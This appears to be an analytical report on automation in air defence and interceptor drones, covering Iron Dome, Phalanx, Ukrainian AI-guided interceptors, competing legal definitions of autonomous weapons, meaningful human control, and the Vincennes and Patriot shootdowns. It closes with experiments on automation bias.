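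The rest of Iron Dome works against drones. Israel finished an upgrade to counter them in March 2021, and according to CSIS the system shot down five drones from Gaza in the fighting that year. Drones can leave people more time to decide whether to fire. The lieutenant recalled that his unit shot down a drone on a reconnaissance flight only after he had asked a superior for permission.

### Automated guns

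Guns that fire without human approval are much older than machine learning. US engineers built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War, and by 2017 SIPRI had counted at least 89 countries with such systems.

The American Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, selects targets with three simple tests. The object must be approaching, its predicted path must lead to the defended point, and its speed must lie within a set range. The gun treats any object that passes these tests as a threat, so it uses track prediction to identify targets as well. SIPRI notes that friend-or-foe systems, which send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer, are uncommon on guns of this type. Crews instead give the guns the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft.

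A straight-line prediction is better suited to a gun that protects a single target than to sorting harmless drones from dangerous ones. A drone must eventually point at its target, and the gun can wait until it does. Waiting becomes risky at jet speed. If the drone makes its last turn 1.5 km away, the gun has 30 seconds at 180 km/h but only nine at 600 km/h. The speed limits set for targets also matter, because a speed range chosen for missiles might exclude a slow propeller drone until the crew adjusts it.

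Because these guns are the last line of defence, SIPRI assumes they normally run with a human on the loop, though it had too little information to be sure.

The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret for use against people, was originally designed to carry out every step without an operator. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the maker, DODAAM, offered it with a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to shoot. DODAAM said that all its customers used this mode, but no other source supports the claim. Because the same turret could run in any of the three modes, inspecting the hardware would not show which one a customer uses in a crisis.

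### Ukrainian interceptors with terminal guidance

Most Ukrainian interceptor crews still do much of the work by hand. In August 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that a crew typically receives a drone's approximate area, height, speed and heading. The pilot flies the interceptor there, searches for the drone by eye, approaches it and attacks. Some interceptors have software that recognises and tracks the target. No recognition system can eliminate error, especially at night or in cloud, although the experts RBC-Ukraine interviewed said this software does.

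In *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat 'Shaheds'*, Shevchenko relays a *New York Times* report of a demonstration of the P1-Sun Long, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, at a test site in central Ukraine. The target was a lightweight replica of a Shahed. A pilot flew the first part of the route, and the software then found the replica and marked it on the screen. When the interceptor was close, the pilot switched on automatic tracking. The decision to attack also remained with the pilot.

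Journalists saw this themselves, but the other details come from SkyFall. The company says it trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, and that its drones have made dozens of interceptions with some use of AI since November, out of thousands of operations. If "dozens" means fewer than 100 and "thousands" means at least 2,000, AI played a part in less than 5% of the operations. SkyFall has not published how often the software lost a target or marked the wrong one.

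Other developers want to automate the interceptor's approach to its target as well. Rusanov (2025), in *Automatic shooting down «Shahed»*, describes Sky Hunter, a program that follows a hostile drone on radar, calculates a course for the interceptor and steers it until the collision. It uses the same interception calculation as the track-prediction example but sends the result straight to the interceptor's controls instead of to a pilot. When Rusanov wrote, the makers had tested it on a training ground, were still preparing it for combat and were looking for investors.

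### The Kharkiv test

The largest claim so far came on 8 June 2026, when Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that a company in Brave1, the state's programme for defence start-ups, had automated 95% of the interception process. The system had passed a combat test in Kharkiv region, he said. According to Fedorov in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, the operator selects a target with one click and the drone flies to intercept it. As the drone gets close, AI recognises the target and steers the drone towards it. The Ministry of Defence describes the same division of work in *Next-generation interceptors*, with the operator selecting the target and giving the command to engage. According to Nasha Niva (2026), the launch is also automated.

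The deputy commander of an air-defence unit in the Khartiia brigade, whose officers had watched the tests, later described less automation than the ministry had announced. In objectiv.tv's *«Донаводится» на Shahed* (2026), he spoke of software that locks on to a Shahed and helps the interceptor home in on it. Several Ukrainian interceptors already had this capability, known as terminal guidance. He may have kept other details to himself, as he also declined to name the manufacturer. His account supports the ministry's claim of automatic homing, but only the ministry's own announcements support automatic launch and approach.

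Neither the minister nor the ministry gave the number of attempts or hits, the distance, the weather or the type of Shahed. A successful interception proves that the sequence can work, but not that it works reliably or against a drone that turns during the approach.

Fedorov also did not say what the 95% measures. If it is a share of time, the operator might spend 15 seconds on a five-minute interception. If it is a share of steps, the operator might perform one in twenty. Either way, the remaining 5% includes the choice of target, which matters more than all the flying. If the software also chose the target, the system might be advertised as 100% automated, a rise of only five points, but the operator would no longer decide whether to attack. The Kharkiv interceptor leaves more of that decision to a person than Iron Dome does, because its operator picks the target instead of just approving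 the software's choice.

However, the software makes part of the decision. The operator clicks on a track, but the interceptor attacks whatever its camera recognises at the end of the flight, which may be a different aircraft. A camera with a 40-degree field of view covers a width of about 360 m at a distance of 500 m, so two drones flying 200 m apart can both be in the picture. If both are Gerans, a mix-up hardly matters. If the second is another crew's interceptor or a friendly aircraft, the software has to tell it apart from the target. How reliably it does so is the most important thing to test, and nobody has published such a test.

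Progress against jet drones was slower. In late August, Fedorov's successor, Yevhen Khmara, said that Ukraine had tested four interceptors against them but still had to bring the interceptors to the required level and build thousands (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*).

### How a prediction gains power without changing

A model can have more influence on who or what gets shot at even if its developers never touch it. Suppose a route model predicts the wrong target for 10 drones out of 100, and each mistake would lead to a wrong weapon assignment. At first, officers see the predictions on a map next to other reports and have time to compare them. Later the software turns the predictions into recommendations, and later still into launch orders. The numbers of mistakes that people catch are invented for illustration:

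| Form of the output | Mistakes that people catch | Wrong assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities on a map | 7 | 3 |
| One recommendation, with ten seconds to approve it | 3 | 7 |
| Launch order without approval | 0 | 10 |

The model is 90% accurate in every row, so testing its accuracy would show no difference between the rows. But more human involvement does not always help, because officers with a map can also overrule correct predictions. If they did so for more than 7 of the 90 drones whose routes the model predicted correctly, the automatic version would make fewer mistakes overall.

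Blanchard and Bruun describe the same shift in terms of risk. A weapon that acts directly on a false identification can cause immediate harm, whereas decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on its output. They add that this distinction can become less clear in practice, depending on how armed forces use the software, and that a person who relies on it too much may come to approve its output passively.

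Moving a system from one level to the next may take very little engineering. If the system cancels the shot when the timer on its approval screen runs out, it is at level 5. If it fires instead, it is at level 6. A programmer might need only a few minutes to change this setting.

Faster drones create pressure to remove the approval. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that these drones can cut a mobile fire team's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. At the speeds assumed earlier, a jet drone needs 18 seconds to cover the distance that a propeller drone flies in a minute. Speed therefore explains only part of the drop, and the six-second figure presumably also reflects later detection of the jet. Earlier warning could recover some of the lost time, which might otherwise be used as an argument for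 removing the approval.

According to Shevchenko, SkyFall is already testing ways to launch interceptors as soon as a radar detects a threat, so that one operator can eventually oversee several missions. A person could still have to approve each attack before impact. But an operator overseeing six interceptors has an average of ten seconds per minute for each, and if two reach their targets at the same time, one must wait for approval or attack without it.

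## Whether prediction makes a weapon autonomous

An interceptor that attacks without waiting for approval is an autonomous weapon under most official definitions. It is less clear whether the software that predicted the drone's route is part of that weapon. If it is, the government that buys it may have to review it as a weapon before using it, and any future limits on autonomous weapons would apply to it. If the software counts only as a source of information, hardly any special rules apply.

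### The American directive

Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 with little change to the core definition. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". As Conn (2016) pointed out in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, this includes weapons that an operator can override. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is therefore autonomous under this definition, even if a sailor is watching it closely. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update.

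Most decision support belongs to a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile in the final stage of its flight. Software can therefore automate nearly every step of an engagement, including all the prediction, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target. The interceptor in the Kharkiv test fits this category, if the ministry described it accurately.

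Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive waives this review for some defensive weapons that an operator supervises and that target only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. These weapons must be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft or on fixed installations with people in them. A night attack by several hundred Gerans is a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle. The revised directive extends the waiver to weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

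A gun that qualifies for the waiver needs one less layer of approval, but it is still an autonomous weapon, and its design must still let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The directive sets no distance for "local", so it is unclear whether a gun 50 km from the power station it protects would qualify.

### The Red Cross definition

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person switches the weapon on, but it attacks when sensor readings match a general description of a target. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

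Software that informs a person who then orders the attack falls outside this definition, because the person triggers the use of force. Automatic air defence meets the definition, and the ICRC makes no exception for defence. In a working paper for UN talks in August 2026, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). These are things that are military in themselves, such as a tank, unlike a bridge that becomes a military objective because an army is using it. A Geran clearly meets this condition, but an unidentified aircraft may not, and the weapon has to identify the aircraft to determine whether it does.

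### The UN group's text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in "loss of life", "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

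The paragraph does not settle whether it covers decision-support software. SIPRI had judged that an earlier draft would not cover AI systems that inform targeting decisions. That draft required the weapon and its technology to form a "functionally integrated" combination, while the final text requires only that they operate together. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the change in wording did not change the meaning.

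Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a networked defence, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, so people cannot always tell beforehand which parts make up the weapon. Read literally, the text could cover software just because it can help choose a target. Sari does not know whether the group intended this.

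The definition does not exempt defensive systems. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record before it adopted the report: the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A gun that can hit a drone can also hit a helicopter, so by this reading it is a lethal autonomous weapon even if its crew uses it only against drones.

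The maker of an interceptor drone might object that it cannot engage anything with a person on board because its software recognises only Gerans. This depends on how accurately the software tells Gerans from other aircraft, and there are no published tests of it.

Under another part of the paragraph, a weapon can fall outside the definition if the personnel planning an attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It remains inside if they specify only a class of targets and leave the system to find the members. For example, the 12 drones now crossing a river are a specific group, while "any Shahed that crosses it tonight" is a class.

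Governments still read parts of the report differently. Türkiye stated for the record that the report does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Many automatic guns on ships would fit that description. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of paragraph 25 "a workable and principled definition" and urged governments not to narrow it.

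### What the review conference decided

The report went to the Convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week, a clear majority of governments supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the Convention makes decisions by consensus, so each government has a veto.

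By 2:00 on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition.

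Russia's delegation had already said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes to the expert group's text. Human Rights Watch also criticised the report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

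Paragraph 25 therefore remains a working description with no legal force of its own. It will probably be the starting point for the new instrument, but any government can reopen it.

### Ukraine's rules

Ukraine appears to have published no definition of an autonomous weapon and no rule on which steps of an interception require a person. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation excluded the defence sector from the plans for AI regulation in its 2024 white paper. The defence ministry's account of the Kharkiv test describes how one system works and does not require other developers to build theirs the same way.

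Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 36 of which requires a government to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Sari points out that if the broad reading of paragraph 25 prevails, sensors and software that feed information to an autonomous weapon might need this review too. For Ukraine, that could include the route-prediction software in Virazh, if the military connected it to a weapon that fires by itself. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, so their armed forces could have different obligations for the same software.

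Ukrainian forces have reportedly gone further than the Kharkiv interceptor. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years ago. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI identified the targets within an area people had selected, and added, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but if it is accurate, no Ukrainian rule prevented the attack.

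### The argument that prediction is not targeting

The official definitions support a simple argument for leaving route prediction unregulated:

1. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets.
2. A predictive model only informs the people who do so.
3. Therefore, a predictive model falls outside the rules.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. The laws of war apply whatever technology an army uses. The GGE on LAWS agreed on this in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the September report has replaced. A commander who relies on a poor prediction when ordering an attack has the same duty to take precautions as one who relies on a poor map. The argument can at most exempt a model from special rules for autonomous weapons, and the UN talks have so far produced no binding ones.

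The narrower conclusion is still important because the special rules under discussion go further than the general law. The December draft, for example, would have had states limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates, and how many targets it can engage by itself. A government could avoid such limits by classifying most of its software as decision support.

### When selection begins

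Critics of the first premise can accept the definition but argue that selection starts long before anyone fires. Suppose 40 drones are approaching and the software displays only the eight it predicts will do the most damage. The officer reviews those eight and approves six, but the software has already ruled out the other 32 without anyone looking at them.

A defender of the argument can reply that every sensor leaves things out. Radar software discards weak echoes, and an observer with binoculars sees only part of the sky. If leaving things out counts as selecting targets, then even a weapon aimed with the help of a human lookout is autonomous.

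This reply works for sensors but less well for rankings. A radar measures an aircraft's position regardless of what the defenders want to protect. To rank drones by expected damage, someone must also assign a value to every substation and warehouse, so the ranking contains a judgement about which drones matter most. Route prediction is closer to radar. If the model gives the substation a 60% probability of being the target, that figure doesn't depend on whether the substation is worth defending.

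But the ranking depends on the prediction. In the earlier weapon-assignment example, a new route prediction alone reassigned the missile from one drone to the other. The route model did not choose the target, but anyone checking that choice also has to check the model. This is a good reason to test route models as thoroughly as weapon-assignment software, whatever their legal category.

Despite the objection, the existing definitions don't cover ranking software that leaves the shot to a person, because they require a system to both select a target and attack it. The UN text also requires the system to identify the target. Governments argued in 2025 over whether to keep the word "identify", as Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, and by January 2026 it was back in the draft, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A strict reading of the word narrows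 the definition and might exclude a weapon that decides by itself whether and when to attack an object, if an officer has first confirmed that the object is hostile.

### Information that leaves one option

The second premise faces a different objection. An officer might have one interceptor crew within reach of a jet drone, and the screen shows a 95% probability that the drone is heading for a substation. The crew must launch within 40 seconds. The officer formally decides, but only one order makes sense, so the prediction seems to have determined the decision.

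Long before machine learning, radar could also leave an officer with only one useful order to give. If radar showed bombers approaching in 1940 and only one squadron could reach them, the controller's only useful order was to send that squadron. Nobody would call the radar an autonomous weapon. With both radar and route prediction, the speed of the attack and the shortage of defenders limit the officer's options, and the officer would have no more options without the information.

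The objection is stronger when software hides a real option. Suppose the model gives the substation a 60% probability and a rail junction 30%, but the screen shows only "intercept on the way to the substation". An officer who saw both numbers might hold the crew back for another minute. By leaving out the junction, the software has made part of the decision. So the second premise is true if the model shows its main alternatives and their probabilities, but doubtful if it shows only a single instruction.

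Defenders of the argument also reply that a definition covering every input would not work in practice. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without that data, so it would be odd to treat the station as part of the weapon. If the definition included weather stations, maps and telephone lines, governments would have to review everything or, more likely, would ignore the requirement.

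The weather station example suggests testing route prediction by removing the software and checking whether the weapon can still find and attack a target by itself. If a battery has both an automatic and a manual mode, the test should apply only to the automatic mode. Otherwise, its maker could claim that no software is essential, because the battery can always fire manually. If the automatic mode stops working without the route prediction, the prediction is part of the autonomous weapon.

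### A forecast that moves crews overnight

Suppose a model forecasts heavy drone use in one sector between 04:00 and 08:00, and a planner moves three interceptor crews there the evening before. The argument works well here because the model has identified no target, no drone is in the air yet, and the crews will have to find and judge each drone themselves. Of the three definitions, only the UN text might cover the forecast, and only on its most literal reading.

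The forecast can still have serious consequences, because the sector the crews left is now more exposed. That is a reason to check the model's accuracy but not to classify the model as a weapon, since a planner who moved the crews in response to an intelligence report would have exposed the same sector.

The answer changes little if the commander also uses the forecast to decide when to switch the sector's guns to automatic mode. The guns are then autonomous weapons for those four hours because the commander switched them over. A useful rule would cover the switch, for instance by specifying who may order automatic mode and for how long, since a rule on forecasts would not cover a commander who made the switch without one.

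### A launch that a person must still confirm

In a more automated defence, the route software predicts where a drone will pass and launches an interceptor towards that point. The interceptor cannot attack until an officer confirms the target. SkyFall's plan to launch as soon as a radar detects a threat could lead to a system like this.

Removing the prediction would stop the automatic launch, so the software is part of the weapon system. But the system is not autonomous under the American definition, provided that the officer really selects the target. It is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition either, because no force reaches the drone without human intervention.

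An automatic launch can give the officer more time to check the target. If the interceptor needs four minutes to reach the drone, the officer can use most of the flight for the check. Spending 30 seconds on the check before launch would leave an interceptor that flies at 250 km/h about 2 km behind where it would otherwise have been.

The answer is less certain under the UN text, which defines autonomy by capability. If the software has a setting that removes the confirmation, the system can arguably attack by itself, even if the crew has never used the setting. In den Bosch's reading supports this, since it is based on what a system can do and not on its purpose. The American directive likewise exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is designed to operate autonomously. An interceptor that physically cannot attack without a signal from the officer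 would fall outside the UN definition.

The prediction does not make this weapon autonomous, but changing the confirmation step would. An inspector should find out what the interceptor does if no answer arrives and who can change that setting.

### A corridor where every unidentified track is a target

Finally, suppose software predicts that tonight's drones will follow a river. A commander authorises automatic guns and interceptors to attack every unidentified track in a 10 km-wide corridor along the river between midnight and 04:00, without anyone approving individual attacks.

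This is an autonomous weapon system under the American and ICRC definitions. It also meets the UN definition if its weapons can kill people, because the commander has chosen only a class of targets and left the system to find them. The Bakhmut swarm reportedly worked in much the same way, with people choosing the area and software choosing the targets.

The American waiver for defensive weapons might not apply, because the corridor could extend far beyond what counts as local defence, and an unidentified track could be a crewed aircraft, which is not just materiel. The ICRC's proposed limit to military objectives by nature would cause a similar problem, since nobody has established what an unidentified object is.

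The corridor limits the area and the time in which the weapons may fire, and the commander could answer that this is a form of human control. The December draft recommended limits of this kind. But the corridor also serves as the evidence that an object inside it is hostile, and a prediction about where drones will fly is poor evidence for that.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that 95% of hostile drones will use the corridor, and five friendly aircraft without working identification signals will also cross it. If Russia sends 100 drones, the corridor will contain about 100 unidentified tracks, 95 of them hostile. If Russia sends two, an expected 1.9 of 6.9 tracks will be hostile, or 28%. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, most of the aircraft it exposes to attack are friendly.

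The prediction has even more influence if the software can move the corridor. If several drones turn west at 02:00 and the software shifts the corridor to follow them, it has changed, without human approval, which aircraft the weapons may attack. The December draft would have had states prevent this by ensuring that a system cannot significantly change the limits of its mission without human intervention.

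Both premises of the argument fail in this case, because no one uses the prediction to make a decision and the prediction is part of the rule by which the weapons select their targets. If the weapons also had to recognise a Geran before firing, the corridor would only determine where they search. The system would still be autonomous, but a friendly helicopter would no longer become a target just by flying along the river.

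## What human control requires when time is short

An officer who has to approve every shot may still have little control over the defence. If the screen shows only "hostile" and a countdown, the officer can press the button or leave it, but has no way of judging which is right. Real control depends on four conditions:

- The officer understands what the software predicts and how often it is wrong. A 60% chance that a drone is heading for a substation is not a 60% chance that the object is a drone.
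- The officer has time to weigh the evidence while a decision can still change the outcome.
- The officer has information that does not come from the prediction, such as a camera picture, a list of friendly flights or a call from another unit.
- The officer can refuse to fire, or stop the attack after launch, and the order takes effect in time.

A person needs all four to have control. An officer who has ten minutes but no independent information cannot check the number the model gives. Someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong will not know when to press a stop button.

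### Accounts of "meaningful human control"

Diplomats and researchers usually discuss these conditions under the name "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. Article 36 (2016) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control the weapon. It concludes that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

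In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre require operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully. They also require designers to test the weapon and armed forces to train its operators. In their view, a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, although everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers.

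The pilot example describes what armed forces already accept, which may not be enough. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) presents a study of 28 air-defence systems by Bode and Tom Watts, who argue that decades of using automated air defence have gradually reduced human control in specific situations. If they are right, current practice is a poor standard for new systems.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to make the idea more precise by building on a theory of free will. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, summarises their two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system must properly understand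 what it does and why that matters morally. An interceptor that breaks off when a friendly aircraft enters its path would meet part of the tracking condition. An engineer far from the command post could satisfy the tracing condition, so it demands less of the duty officer than the four conditions above.

Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to regulate anything. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that it could become an "empty platitude". In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026), Holland Michel writes that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises control by writing the targeting code years earlier. He proposes "mindful" control instead, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted.

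Article 36 argued that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague as "meaningful" until governments spell out what they require. The same is true of "mindful". Although "meaningful human control" is a vague phrase, the conditions behind it can be specific enough to test. After an accident, investigators can establish how many seconds an officer had and what was on the screen much more easily than whether the officer's mind was wandering.

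Human control need not be equally strict everywhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single rule for all autonomous weapons. They suggest that milder control may be enough for some systems that defend against incoming rockets and missiles, and for weapons used in very limited surroundings. A gun that guards one power station fits the second case better than a network of interceptors covering a whole region.

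### How the seconds divide

Suppose a radar beside a power station detects a drone 20 km away, flying straight towards it. At 185 km/h the drone arrives in about 6.5 minutes, and at 550 km/h in about 2.2 minutes. The officer has only part of that time to decide, because the station's crew must destroy the drone at least 3 km away, and their interceptor, which flies at 250 km/h, needs time to reach it.

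| | Propeller drone, 185 km/h | Jet drone, 550 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| From detection until the drone is 3 km away | 331 s | 111 s |
| Confirming the track | 20 s | 20 s |
| Preparing and launching the interceptor | 30 s | 30 s |
| Interceptor's flight to the meeting point | 43 s | 43 s |
| Left for identification, weapon assignment and approval | 238 s | 18 s |

The jet drone is three times as fast, but the officer has only a thirteenth of the time, because the other steps take as long as before.

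When several drones arrive together, an officer must divide the remaining time among them. If each drone needs 15 seconds of attention, one officer can handle 15 propeller drones at once but only one jet drone. With six jet drones, the officer would have three seconds for each. More officers help only if each has separate targets and a crew to carry out the orders.

Earlier detection is the most direct way to gain time. Each extra kilometre of detection range gives the officer 6.5 more seconds against the jet, so detecting it at 26.4 km instead of 20 km would raise the officer's time from 18 seconds to a minute. If automation cut the time for confirming the track and launching from 50 seconds to 5, the officer would have 63 seconds even with detection at 20 km. But the officer would gain nothing if commanders used the saved time to engage more drones with the same staff.

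Route prediction can also give officers more time. If sensors have followed a drone for half an hour and the software has identified a power station as a likely target, officers can check the track against friendly flights long before the drone comes within 20 km of the station. That leaves only the choice of weapon and the final approval for the last seconds.

### A climbing airliner over the Persian Gulf

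On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the military. The airliner climbed steadily on a course towards the ship. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain, Will Rogers, had it shot down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the climb. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles (28 km) away. The crew member who passed on track information then began to report that the aircraft was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, when the airliner was at about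 13,000 feet (4,000 m) and still climbing. Three others on watch also believed that it was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had concluded this independently.

Another mix-up probably led the crew to identify the airliner as an F-14. An operator had left the query for identification signals pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on, so the military code he read may have come from a different aircraft.

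The inquiry contains different views of how much these errors mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship, had not answered warnings and might have been connected with the gunboats. The investigating admiral wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. Both men were judging their own armed forces, but loyalty to the crew is a less plausible explanation for the admiral's remark.

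According to a later account, the way the system numbered its tracks was partly to blame. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474, and heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots. The computer had since given that number to a US Navy jet, which was descending at that speed, so on this account the sensor data were correct but were for the wrong aircraft.

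The captain of another American ship nearby, USS Sides, saw on radar that the aircraft was climbing gradually and concluded that it was an airliner. He wrongly assumed that Vincennes had better information, so he did not pass on his conclusion.

### A descending Tornado over Kuwait

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The first mistake came from the battery's software, which had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

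The computer classified missiles partly by their flight profile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a landing aircraft could meet them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system failed at tracking, because its classifications did not depend on which missiles Iraq had.

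Other safeguards also failed. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted identification query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

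The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to a separate US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and fired from a range of 25 km.

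The Register (2004) reported that a Patriot missile also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both Patriot accidents partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings.

The Vincennes crew trusted the recorded data too little, and the Patriot crew trusted the computer too much. The altitude recorded on the Vincennes was a measurement. The Patriot computer's label, "anti-radiation missile", was an inference about what an object was and what it would do. A drone's predicted target is also an inference. A display that shows measurements and inferences in the same way encourages officers to trust them equally.

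In both cases, the crew that fired did not receive independent information about the aircraft. The USS Sides had a second view of the airliner but did not send it, and the Patriot crew had no equipment to receive one. Accurate outside information might have prevented either attack, regardless of who or what made the first mistake.

### What experiments show about trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

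Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell pictures of their own side's aircraft from pictures of the enemy's by features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which they could follow or ignore. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

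Participants changed their answers in 23% of all cases where they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it too much and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, the figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants were right only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Following an adviser may be quite reasonable for someone who can barely do the task.

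In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The researchers used only the easier rounds, to see whether people followed advice they could have recognised as wrong.

| | Public | Cadets |
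|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Kept their answer when the AI advice was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first two percentages are shares of all the rounds analysed, including rounds where that mistake was impossible. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice, so it measures automation bias better. By either measure, the cadets made the mistake less than half as often.

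The 45% seems to overstate how often people rejected good advice, possibly by a lot. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion and say that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals suggest that they also counted rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and nobody had any reason to change it. The 702 members of the public had 3,510 easier rounds between them, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number analysed, and the cadets' total matches in the same way.

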